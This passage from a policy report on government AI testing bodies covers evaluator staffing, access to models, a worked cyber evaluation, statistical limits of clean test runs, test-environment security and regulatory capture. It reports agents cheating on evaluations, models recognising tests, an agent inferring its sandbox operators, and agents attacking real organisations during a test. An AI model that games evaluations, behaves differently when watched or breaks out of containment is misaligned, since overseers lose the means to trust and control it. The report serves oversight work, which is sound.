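In the last case, the small team ends up no better off than before it used agents, because harder safeguards take up all the time the agents saved. Better agents would help, but even if they did all 8 weeks of work instantly and needed no checking, the remaining 4 weeks would limit the gain to a factor of three.

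When AI agents run tests, it is hard to do without people who check their work. CAISI has published research on how AI agents cheat on evaluations. An agent that runs a test could take similar shortcuts, such as reporting that an attack failed after barely trying it. AISI's incident in the summer of 2026 showed that testers' agents can also do things nobody asked for. An agent that marks answers may share blind spots with the model under test if both come from the same lab, so a team should use a different developer's model for marking.

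Reviewers can check a random sample of transcripts instead of reading them all. If a reviewer reads 60 and finds no cheating, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the transcripts contain any. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 transcripts, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number read. This works only if the reviewer can recognise cheating, which requires a specialist. When results would justify releasing a dangerous model, a person should read every transcript, whatever the sample shows.

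Agents also shift some spending from salaries to computing. AISI warned in July that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). IFP's plan for CAISSI budgets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. A team that relies heavily on agents would probably need more, and should be able to move money between salaries and computing during the year.

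## Getting access to models and testing them

Even a well-staffed team can judge only what a lab lets it see. Government testers usually get more access than the public chat interface provides but less than the lab itself has, and the details of that access determine which questions they can answer.

### Levels of access

Testers with "black-box" access send a model requests and read its replies, and sometimes the reasoning it writes first. "Grey-box" access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. With "white-box" access, testers can examine everything that happens inside the model and train it further. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes these levels of access and adds that testers also need information about the model and enough time.

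The public version of a model is the right one for testing safeguards, because attackers will face it, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do. If a released chatbot refuses to explain how to make anthrax, testers learn that the safeguard held that time, but not whether the model could provide a working recipe. To find out, they need a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse. A government should ask for both versions, since it can't tell how much depends on the safeguards until it knows what the model can do without them.

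With access to the weights, testers can briefly train the model on examples of a task it failed. If it then does the task well, it probably had most of the ability already. They can also study its internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. Labs have good reasons to be careful about giving this access, because anyone who steals the weights has the model, and even word probabilities can reveal details of its design. Testers do not always need a copy, though. Under "structured access", the lab keeps the weights on its own computers and lets testers run certain tools on them through an interface.

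Testing a model does not show how a lab monitors its models or what has gone wrong there recently. Governments need documents, logs and conversations with staff to find that out.

| Access | Questions it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public version | Do the safeguards stop a determined attacker? | What the model could do without them |
| Version without safeguards | What can the model do for someone who gets past the safeguards? | Whether the model is holding back during the test |
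| Weights, or structured access to them | Does the model have abilities it does not show? Does it recognise tests? | How people use it and how the lab controls it |
| Internal documents and logs | Does the lab's safety claim follow from its evidence? What happened in an incident? How fast are unreleased models improving? | Anything the lab did not record or did not hand over |
| Staff interviews | What do the lab's figures mean, and which ones do its own people doubt? | Whether the staff are right |

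Time matters as much as depth. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo, another evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, indicates how long different tests take. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they turn up something worrying, manual work such as devising new attacks takes another week or two. Full attacks by outside experts, and experiments that compare people who use the model with people who don't, can take several weeks. Testers with less than a week can therefore run the automated tests but have little time to check the results.

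Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to how much a model has changed. A minor update might need only black-box access and basic information, while a model far more capable than the last would justify white-box access and full information. The rule is sensible, but the lab knows the size of the change first, so a government that adopts the rule needs a few quick tests of its own to check the lab's description.

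### Voluntary and legal access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to compel access. Labs have voluntarily given it extensive access, including to unreleased models with their safeguards switched off, and have let it attack the systems they use to monitor their own AI. But AISI can lose access without any change in British policy, as it did for 17 days in September 2026, when the White House asked labs to withhold new models.

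The American executive order of June 2026 also depends on the companies' consent, but it sets up one procedure for every lab that takes part. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised the testing framework in August, weeks after rogue agents had breached several companies. The government has a window of up to 30 days before a model goes to "trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure. That is at most about 21 working days, enough for most of the intensive tests that AISI describes.

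However, the order's tests cover only hacking, and the threshold that triggers the 30 days is classified. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the order does not publicly define the models it covers or give criteria for choosing trusted partners. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a particular model should have gone through the process or whether it passed.

The European Union's AI Act gives it a legal right to access models. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, either to check compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate a serious risk across the Union. The Commission can ask for access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.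 Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a company that refuses these requests. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers still leave gaps. The act does not require developers to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. It applies to models on the European market, so it is debatable whether it covers a model that an American lab uses only internally. The code of practice that accompanies the act calls for labs to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues found no explanation of what that means in practice. An office also can't make much use of a right to evaluate models without the engineers and computers to do it.

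In Britain, a parliamentary committee now backs the case for legal powers. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, praised AISI's work but found that a lab that cooperates only voluntarily may withhold a new model until release, keep an incident to itself, or carry on as planned when the government disagrees with it about safety. So even if AISI got full access, tested a model thoroughly and concluded that it was dangerous, the company could still release it.

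Several of the ten gaps the committee identified concern evidence: Britain has no statutory right of access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, no required safety evidence before release and no mandatory reporting of incidents. Other gaps include the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model, weak safeguards for irreversible open-weight releases, and poor protection for whistleblowers. The committee thought that closing the gaps might require combining targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

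A legal right of access has its own difficulties. Most frontier labs are outside British jurisdiction, so Parliament's main leverage is its control over whether they can sell in Britain. During those 17 days in September, a British access law would have made the labs choose between two governments, and they might have obeyed the American one. Labs might also stop volunteering more access than the law required. The AI Security Institute (AISI) itself is not asking for compulsion. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute wants to contribute to an industry effort on standards and is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

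Even so, the committee is right that Britain needs a statutory minimum. The law could cover the essentials, such as a version of each new frontier model without safeguards, the lab's own test results and quick reports of incidents. Interviews and white-box work depend more on cooperation, so AISI could continue to negotiate those.

Such a law should also give a right of access as soon as a lab starts using a powerful model internally. The American window opens shortly before a model goes to trusted partners, British testing usually comes shortly before release, and European law applies mainly to models on the market. But AISI wrote in October that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Earlier access would catch problems that a test in the last fortnight before release would miss.

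### An evaluation from start to finish

AISI's test of two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, shows how an evaluation works in practice.

Testers start with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how, which shapes every later choice. If the feared attacker is a novice, for example, the testers should write prompts the way a novice would. For Zero Energy, the threat was an AI agent that breaks into a well-secured company network without human help. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, in effect assuming that the attacker had already got past them.

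The second step is to design the task. An earlier AISI network, "The Last Ones", was small and weakly defended, and in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that a later network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended defensive practices.

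The next step is to choose a baseline, because a score means little on its own. AISI compares models with people or with other models. Here it used an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the comparison shows how quickly the ability has grown. To judge the danger, a minister would also want to know how long a skilled human team would need on the same network.

The testers then run the models repeatedly, since the same model can succeed once and fail the next time.

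| Model | Runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The costs cover use of the model but not the five months of building.

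The time limit on a run can change the conclusion. If the AI Security Institute (AISI) had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed more than half of them, and a reader might have concluded that it usually could not break in. A study listed in *Updates on AISI's work* found more generally that raising the limit on computing changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move.

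After the runs, people have to read the transcripts, because a success can be fake. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Transcripts also show how a model succeeded. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its networks before.

The last step is to report the results. AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published a summary and a technical paper on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. AISI stated the test's limits, including the disabled safeguards and the setup error that gave the models extra access, and said the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking.

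### What the result says about real attacks

A successful test proves that a model can do at least what it did in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound, and adds that nobody can be sure how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. For Zero Energy, the lower bound is high, because two models can break into a network that professionals tried to secure, on their own and at a price almost any criminal could afford.

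The setup error makes the bound less precise. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed, the error can't explain the jump between models, but it may have made the newer models faster or more reliable. Rerunning the test without the error would show how much it mattered.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the public version of the model still has the safeguards that AISI switched off, but these may not help for long. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, people could be running models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, with no working safeguards, by mid-2027.

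The absence of defenders is a more lasting limitation. A real company may have staff or software watching for intruders, so an attacker has to avoid notice as well as find a way in. In a separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time on short tests of evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although the newer model was better at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Evasion, which Zero Energy did not test, therefore seems to be the skill that improved least up to GPT-6 Astra. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

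That is somewhat reassuring for a bank with a good security team, but an agent that needs only five hours could finish overnight, before anyone reads the alerts. The test conditions are closer to those at a hospital where nobody watches the network at night.

The result also limits what testers can learn from Zero Energy. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Now that two models break in every time, it can still show whether the next model is faster or cheaper, but not how much harder a network that model could defeat. If a replacement takes another five months to build, it may be too easy by the time it is ready.

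### How much can a clean record prove?

Suppose a team runs a model 20 times and it never tries to escape its test environment. The model might still do so fairly often. If it tries in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing 20 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^20. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the results cannot rule out at the usual level of confidence:

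*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So the behaviour could still occur in up to about 14% of runs (a one-sided 95% bound). By the same reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate at breaking into Zero Energy is probably at least 78% under the conditions tested, because it succeeded 12 times out of 12.

One of AISI's own tests shows how easily a short series can mislead. In July 2026 agents in 10 of 122 runs of a single cyber challenge took action against real people and organisations on the internet, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. That is about 8% of runs. If every run had carried the same 8% risk, a team that stopped after 20 would have had an 18% chance of seeing nothing wrong. (AISI ran the challenge on several models, so the true risk probably varied.)

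Reducing the bound from 14% to 1% takes about 300 clean runs. If each cost $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy typically did, the total would be about $50,000. A government testing body can afford that, but finding people to check 300 long transcripts is harder.

Models that recognise tests undermine the calculation, which assumes that models behave the same way in tests as in use. If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, even a thousand clean test runs reveal little about how it behaves with customers. Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to conceal from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. White-box access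 may help testers detect when a model recognises a test, and logs from real use show how it behaves outside tests.

### Evidence that labs hold back

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research shows that an evaluator can learn a lot inside a lab, though little of it may reach anyone else. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees, and conducted about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from METR's report that lists what they saw, including training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

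This access to unreleased models affected the answer. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of ability, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace, but the unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

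The figure is less certain than the interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

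A government would most like to know whether the acceleration will continue, and the redactions are most damaging on that question. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop it, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Experts outside the two organisations might interpret that evidence differently, but they cannot assess it from the published report.

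Anthropic redacted details that it said could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but it hardly applies to a handful of officials with security clearance. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena the company for the full report, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena would get the documents, but agreeing on access before the work starts would be better, because officials could still ask METR to look at something else.

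The work takes few people, but getting labs to grant access is difficult. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 28 person-weeks. A government that wanted to examine five labs this closely every year would need about 140 person-weeks, or roughly three full-time staff.

### Keeping the test environment secure

Evaluators also have to control the models they test. AISI's July incident began as a routine evaluation. The agents had open internet access, because real attackers have it too, and some of their safety filters were off. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI published an account a week later. In at least one case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install.

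Earlier that month, AISI had described using frontier models to search its research platform for configuration faults. Such checks are useful, but they would not have prevented this, because the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work about two months later. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a reassessment of how AISI designs the tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre helped, and AISI said more work remained.

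An agent cut off from the internet may appear less capable than it would be if an attacker were using it, because it can't look up a newly published weakness or download a tool. Testers can recover some of the realism by copying useful websites and software into the sealed environment, but the copies go out of date, and an obviously artificial internet gives the model another clue that it is being tested. If a test needs the live internet, the safest arrangement is probably to limit the agent to a short list of permitted sites and have a person who can stop the run immediately.

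Two months is also a long time for a government to go without its most important tests. A testing body should have a second, separate environment ready, so that a fault in one does not halt all testing. Security failures can also limit access, because a lab that hears of agents escaping from a government's systems has good reason to refuse that government its weights. AISI's prompt disclosure probably preserved more trust than silence would have. Until a testing body can show that its own systems are secure, it should use structured access and leave the weights on the lab's computers.

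## Limiting the influence of AI companies

A government testing body needs access to a lab's models and documents, and it often hires the lab's former staff. It can't do its job without all three, but each gives the lab some influence over what the body finds and publishes.

Capture occurs when a public body's decisions steadily shift towards the interests of the industry it oversees. The best-known version of the idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. His examples included state limits on the weight of trucks, which helped the railways, and licences that kept newcomers out of certain occupations.

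AISI and CAISI do not issue licences, but a lab would still benefit if their testers played down a dangerous result, withheld it until after a release, or exaggerated the danger of a rival's product. Frontier AI also meets three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) links to a higher risk of capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

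### A test for capture

Stigler thought one could infer a regulation's real purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any public decision benefits somebody, so a search for winners will nearly always succeed. They also show that some famous evidence of capture is weak. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' views as it got older. Scholars have often quoted his letter as proof of capture, although it only records what one interested lawyer expected.

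Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this shift, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

If a government restricted open-weight models because AISI found them nearly as good at hacking as closed ones, labs that sell closed models would benefit from having fewer cheap competitors. That benefit alone would not show capture. A critic would also have to explain why the public was better off with the open models, show that the restriction departed from the evidence, and find signs, such as emails or drafts, that the labs had caused the decision.

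Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or starting again. They use "corrosive" capture to describe an industry getting rules or enforcement weakened. In recent decades, this has worried people more than the barriers to competitors that Stigler described.

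*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues with funding from the research organisation RAND, reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts about American policy, held in January and February 2024. Most interviewees worried about corrosive capture, which leads to weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition. Most did not think that companies had already captured AI policy. However, the sample was small, and the interviews predate almost everything that has happened to the two testing bodies.

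More recent criticism is harsher. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's control of narrative and regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law. There is plenty of evidence that AI companies try to influence policy, but it supports only the third part of the test. Critics still have to show that policy changed and that the public was worse off for it.

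The test is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss some real cases. It is a good standard for accusing a public body of capture but too strict for deciding on precautions. For example, a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case without anyone having to prove bias.

### Four routes of influence

Money is the most familiar way for companies to influence their regulators. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes the US Office of Thrift Supervision as perhaps the worst of the American bank regulators before the 2008 crisis. The office was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and seemed to attract them by promising lenient supervision. It let one lender, IndyMac, backdate new capital to look healthier than it was. AISI and CAISI do not depend on fees from labs, so the financial pressure falls mainly on individual staff.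 A tester who could earn several times as much at a lab next year has a reason not to annoy it, even if nobody there ever mentions a job.

The second route to influence is dependence on company information. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how American companies can overwhelm an agency that is writing a rule. The law requires the agency to consider everything it receives, so companies can send far more technical material than its staff can absorb, and opponents with less money drop out. Wagner argues that this overwhelms even officials who are determined to resist, and that it sometimes happens when the companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone.

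The usual complaint about AI companies is that they disclose too little. Nine of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed raised selective disclosure or withholding, and only one raised information overload. Both can happen at once, since a lab can supply hundreds of pages of test results and leave out the most important measurement.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment of the company's research. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the redacted material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to check METR's work. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a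 confidential copy by 11 December and pointed out that a company can keep something from its competitors and still show it to a parliamentary committee. His argument seems right, but as of 5 December the committee still depended on Anthropic to accept it.

The third route is a shared outlook, which Kwak calls cultural capture. He thinks self-interest alone can't explain why American regulators were so lenient before 2008, because many of them sincerely believed that deregulation served the public. According to ProMarket, Kwak identified three reasons officials adopt an industry's views: they see its people as members of their own group, look up to them, or know them socially. All three may well apply to an AI tester. One researcher told Wei and colleagues about a conversation at an AI ethics conference with a small group of people who were very critical of corporate influence. When asked,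 a large share of them said they had at some point been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI lab.

A shared outlook is hard to prove or correct. Kwak warns that a policy's bad results do not show that it was unreasonable when officials chose it. The bias can also work against the labs. People who left a lab because they distrusted it may see danger too readily. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the possibility that groups with something to lose from AI, such as lawyers and the health care industry, could also capture a regulator.

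The fourth route is companies' control of access to their models, which matters most for AISI. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. The White House asked labs to withhold new models that month, so the refusal may be weak evidence of what the company itself wanted. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Britain does not require anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a lab refuses early access.

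A body that fears losing access can favor the lab without falsifying a result. It can choose milder words, give the lab an extra week to respond, or pick a less awkward subject for its next study, and outsiders would probably never know.

### The case for and against hiring from the labs

People who have trained frontier models know which internal measurements a lab keeps, so they know what to ask for. They also know which test results are easy to make look good. Without them, a government depends more heavily on the lab's own account, as the FAA did with Boeing. Geoffrey Irving had led teams at labs and brought AISI knowledge it could hardly have gained from published papers.

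Recruits from AI labs may still own shares in their former employer, have friends there and hope to go back. They may also have absorbed its view of how much risk is normal, which is harder to detect than a shareholding. Hiring them therefore makes a government less dependent on companies for information but more exposed to the industry's money and outlook.

On balance, governments should hire people from AI labs, because a body that can't understand a lab's evidence can't form an independent view of it. But they should avoid hiring mostly from one lab, and should have these hires work alongside people from universities, security agencies and other industries.

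People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic, then at the UK's AISI, and then moved to OpenAI. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded AISI, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. Nobody has shown that any of them did a company a favour while in government, but current staff can see from these moves that a lab is a likely next employer.

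Governments add to the problem when they sign wide-ranging agreements with labs. In February 2025 Britain announced AISI's new name and, on the same day, an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services. An agreement with OpenAI that July covered public services, infrastructure investment and sharing technical information with AISI. A minister who wants a lab's software and data centres has more to lose when AISI finds something wrong with that lab's model. Governments should therefore negotiate testing separately from purchases and investment, and publish the testing terms, including who decides what AISI may say and when.

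### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

Matt Clifford wrote Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan and had been the prime minister's adviser on AI. He was also the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research. On 2 September 2026, it became public that he was joining Anthropic as managing director of international affairs. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that the job covers the company's dealings with governments outside North America, and that Clifford planned to remain chair of ARIA.

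Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. She noted that much of the research ARIA funds involves AI, and asked what assessment officials had made, how they would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal (standing aside from particular decisions).

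Matt Clifford decided on 6 September to resign as chair of ARIA. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want his new role at Anthropic to become "a distraction". The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Stan points out that the facts fit both accounts.

Chris McDonald, the science minister, replied for the government on 18 September. McDonald (2026) disclosed that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and assessed real and perceived conflicts. In August they agreed that Clifford could stay if he stood aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help it. After the resignation, McDonald let him remain until 6 November under stricter terms. Clifford had to stand aside from decisions on the wider AI sector that might disproportionately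 benefit Anthropic, ARIA could not agree any partnership with the company, and the agency had to report to the department every two weeks. McDonald said he was confident in these measures, but asked officials to look for ways to strengthen how the department handles conflicts. He did not answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal to resolve.

No public evidence shows that ARIA made a decision in Anthropic's favour, so the case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test. But the August arrangement was a mistake. Recusal works when a conflict affects only a few decisions. The chair of an agency with so much AI research would have had to recuse himself often or take part in decisions that mattered to his employer. He would also have seen the research plans of people who might compete with Anthropic, and could not have forgotten them at his other job.

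Clifford's departure from ARIA solved only part of the problem. In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy*, Darling (2026) complains that British start-ups will now compete against the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was supposed to be their champion. Clifford took his contacts and his knowledge of government with him, and only a waiting period before the new job, or limits on what he could do in it, would have helped with that.

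### Rules for individuals

Disclosure of interests is the easiest remedy, but it does less than people expect. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high gave inflated advice. When they had to disclose this incentive, they inflated their advice further, and the guessers did not correct for it enough. Disclosure is useful mainly if a manager acts on it, such as by giving the work to another tester. It takes staff very little time, though they give up some privacy. Senior staff should publish their interests, and everyone else should at least register them with the employer.

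Divestment, or selling the shares, removes the financial interest. The US Food and Drug Administration generally bars its employees from owning shares in companies that it significantly regulates. Such a rule is a greater sacrifice in AI, where a researcher's shares may be worth more than many years of government pay. Shares in an unlisted company can also be hard to sell, and a large sale may bring a large tax bill. American law lets federal officials defer the capital gains tax when they have to sell because of a conflict, and other governments could copy this. Some good candidates will still refuse to sell, but a testing body should accept losing them rather than exempt anyone who helps decide what it says about a lab. It could still consult them part-time, without giving them a say in those decisions.

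Two studies of the FDA's advisory committees show what recusal might achieve. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings on drugs and found that members with conflicts of interest rarely recused themselves. Excluding their votes would have made the results less favourable to the drugs without reversing any outcome. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied nearly 1,400 committee members over 15 years. Members with ties only to the drug's maker tended to vote for the drug, while members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias.

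If AI is similar, the concern is hires who have spent their whole career at a single lab. Excluding them completely would deprive the team of its best knowledge of that lab, and might delay a test that has to finish within a week. A former OpenAI researcher could instead explain how OpenAI runs its tests, and leave the verdict on its models to someone else for the first year or two.

Cooling-off periods make officials wait before they take a job in the industry they oversaw. The evidence on whether the prospect of such jobs corrupts officials is mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later left to defend companies against it had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show off their skill, though lawyers in the Washington office were an exception. But Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American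 patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

Testers who attack safeguards are probably more like the lawyers, because labs want to hire people who are good at finding faults. A director who negotiates agreements with labs is more like the patent examiners, because labs benefit directly from generous terms.

Few researchers would take a government post if everyone who left one had to wait a long time before joining an AI lab. A typical engineer would lose more in lab salary over a year's wait than a two-year government post would pay, and much of what a tester knows would be out of date by the end of the wait. It would be better to bar all senior staff from lobbying their former colleagues for two years after they leave, and to make only directors and lead negotiators wait before joining a lab, perhaps for six months on full pay. Testers who are discussing a job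 with a lab should stop working on its models the day those discussions begin.

### Rules for the institution

Rules for individuals do little about a lab's control over money, information and access, which are problems for the whole institution.

Public funding keeps AI companies from paying the people who test their models. Medicines regulation shows that the conditions attached to industry money can matter as much as the money. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines. Reviews became much faster, but Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. An AI company that paid for government testing would probably want deadlines too.

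Private evaluators face more direct pressure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares evaluators that depend on labs for revenue to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which collected fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. It also simulates a market with this dependence. In the runs that used language models, one developer's market share rose by about eight percentage points while it put slightly less into safety. The simulation is weak evidence about real companies, but the experience of the rating agencies also suggests that this dependence is a risk.

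*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a pooled fund that all participating labs would pay into and an independent body would manage. Evaluators would no longer depend on a single lab for money, though they would still depend on the industry as a whole. Taxes are a more independent source of funding for a government's own testers, but the testers must then compete with every other public service for money and can end up with little, as CAISSI's small budget shows. A levy on labs could pay for more testing if the law fixed the amount and directed it to the treasury, so that no lab could threaten to withdraw it.

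A legal right of access would do most to reduce a testing body's need to stay on good terms with labs. A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to submit its trial data, so the regulator does not have to win its goodwill. By contrast, even Byrne's committee in Britain has had to ask twice for a report about risks to the public. House of Commons committees can formally send for papers, but they have little means of making a company comply. But legislation takes a year or more, and it would not stop a testing body from sharing the labs' outlook.

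Rival sources of expertise can limit the influence of AI companies. *Who Can Say No?* describes how NASA has a separate team check any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. The team has its own engineers, managers and budget, because independence in only one of these is not enough. Wei and colleagues likewise recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, with funding that does not come from industry. For AI, this would mean paying for university groups and their computers, and letting a few of the groups repeat AISI's most important tests. Repeating a test may add weeks, so governments should do it only for results that would be used to justify releasing a dangerous model.

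Labs can also check one another. Wagner suggests setting dominant companies against each other so that officials don't have to investigate everything themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. A competitor has the skill and the motive to find flaws in a safety claim. It may also exaggerate what it finds, so a government would need its own staff to judge the criticism.

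In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their labs with employee-like privileges. This should give the evaluators much better information. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that tensions over publishing findings already threaten their independence. They will also work and eat lunch with the people they assess, as bank supervisors sometimes do, so the labs should rotate them regularly and someone other than the labs should control what they publish.

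Publication lets outsiders see whether a testing body has gone easy on a lab. The FDA publishes its reviewers' reports on the drugs it approves, often including their disagreements. AISI could do something similar, with secrets removed, and list every request for access that a lab refused or cut short. Labs need a chance to correct errors and protect confidential details before a report comes out, but ten working days should be enough. AISI should then publish a record of the changes each lab requested and which of them AISI made. That would make it awkward for a lab to ask AISI to call a "serious" weakness "limited". Publishing this material would take staff time, and some labs might share less at first.

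## Protecting advice from political interference

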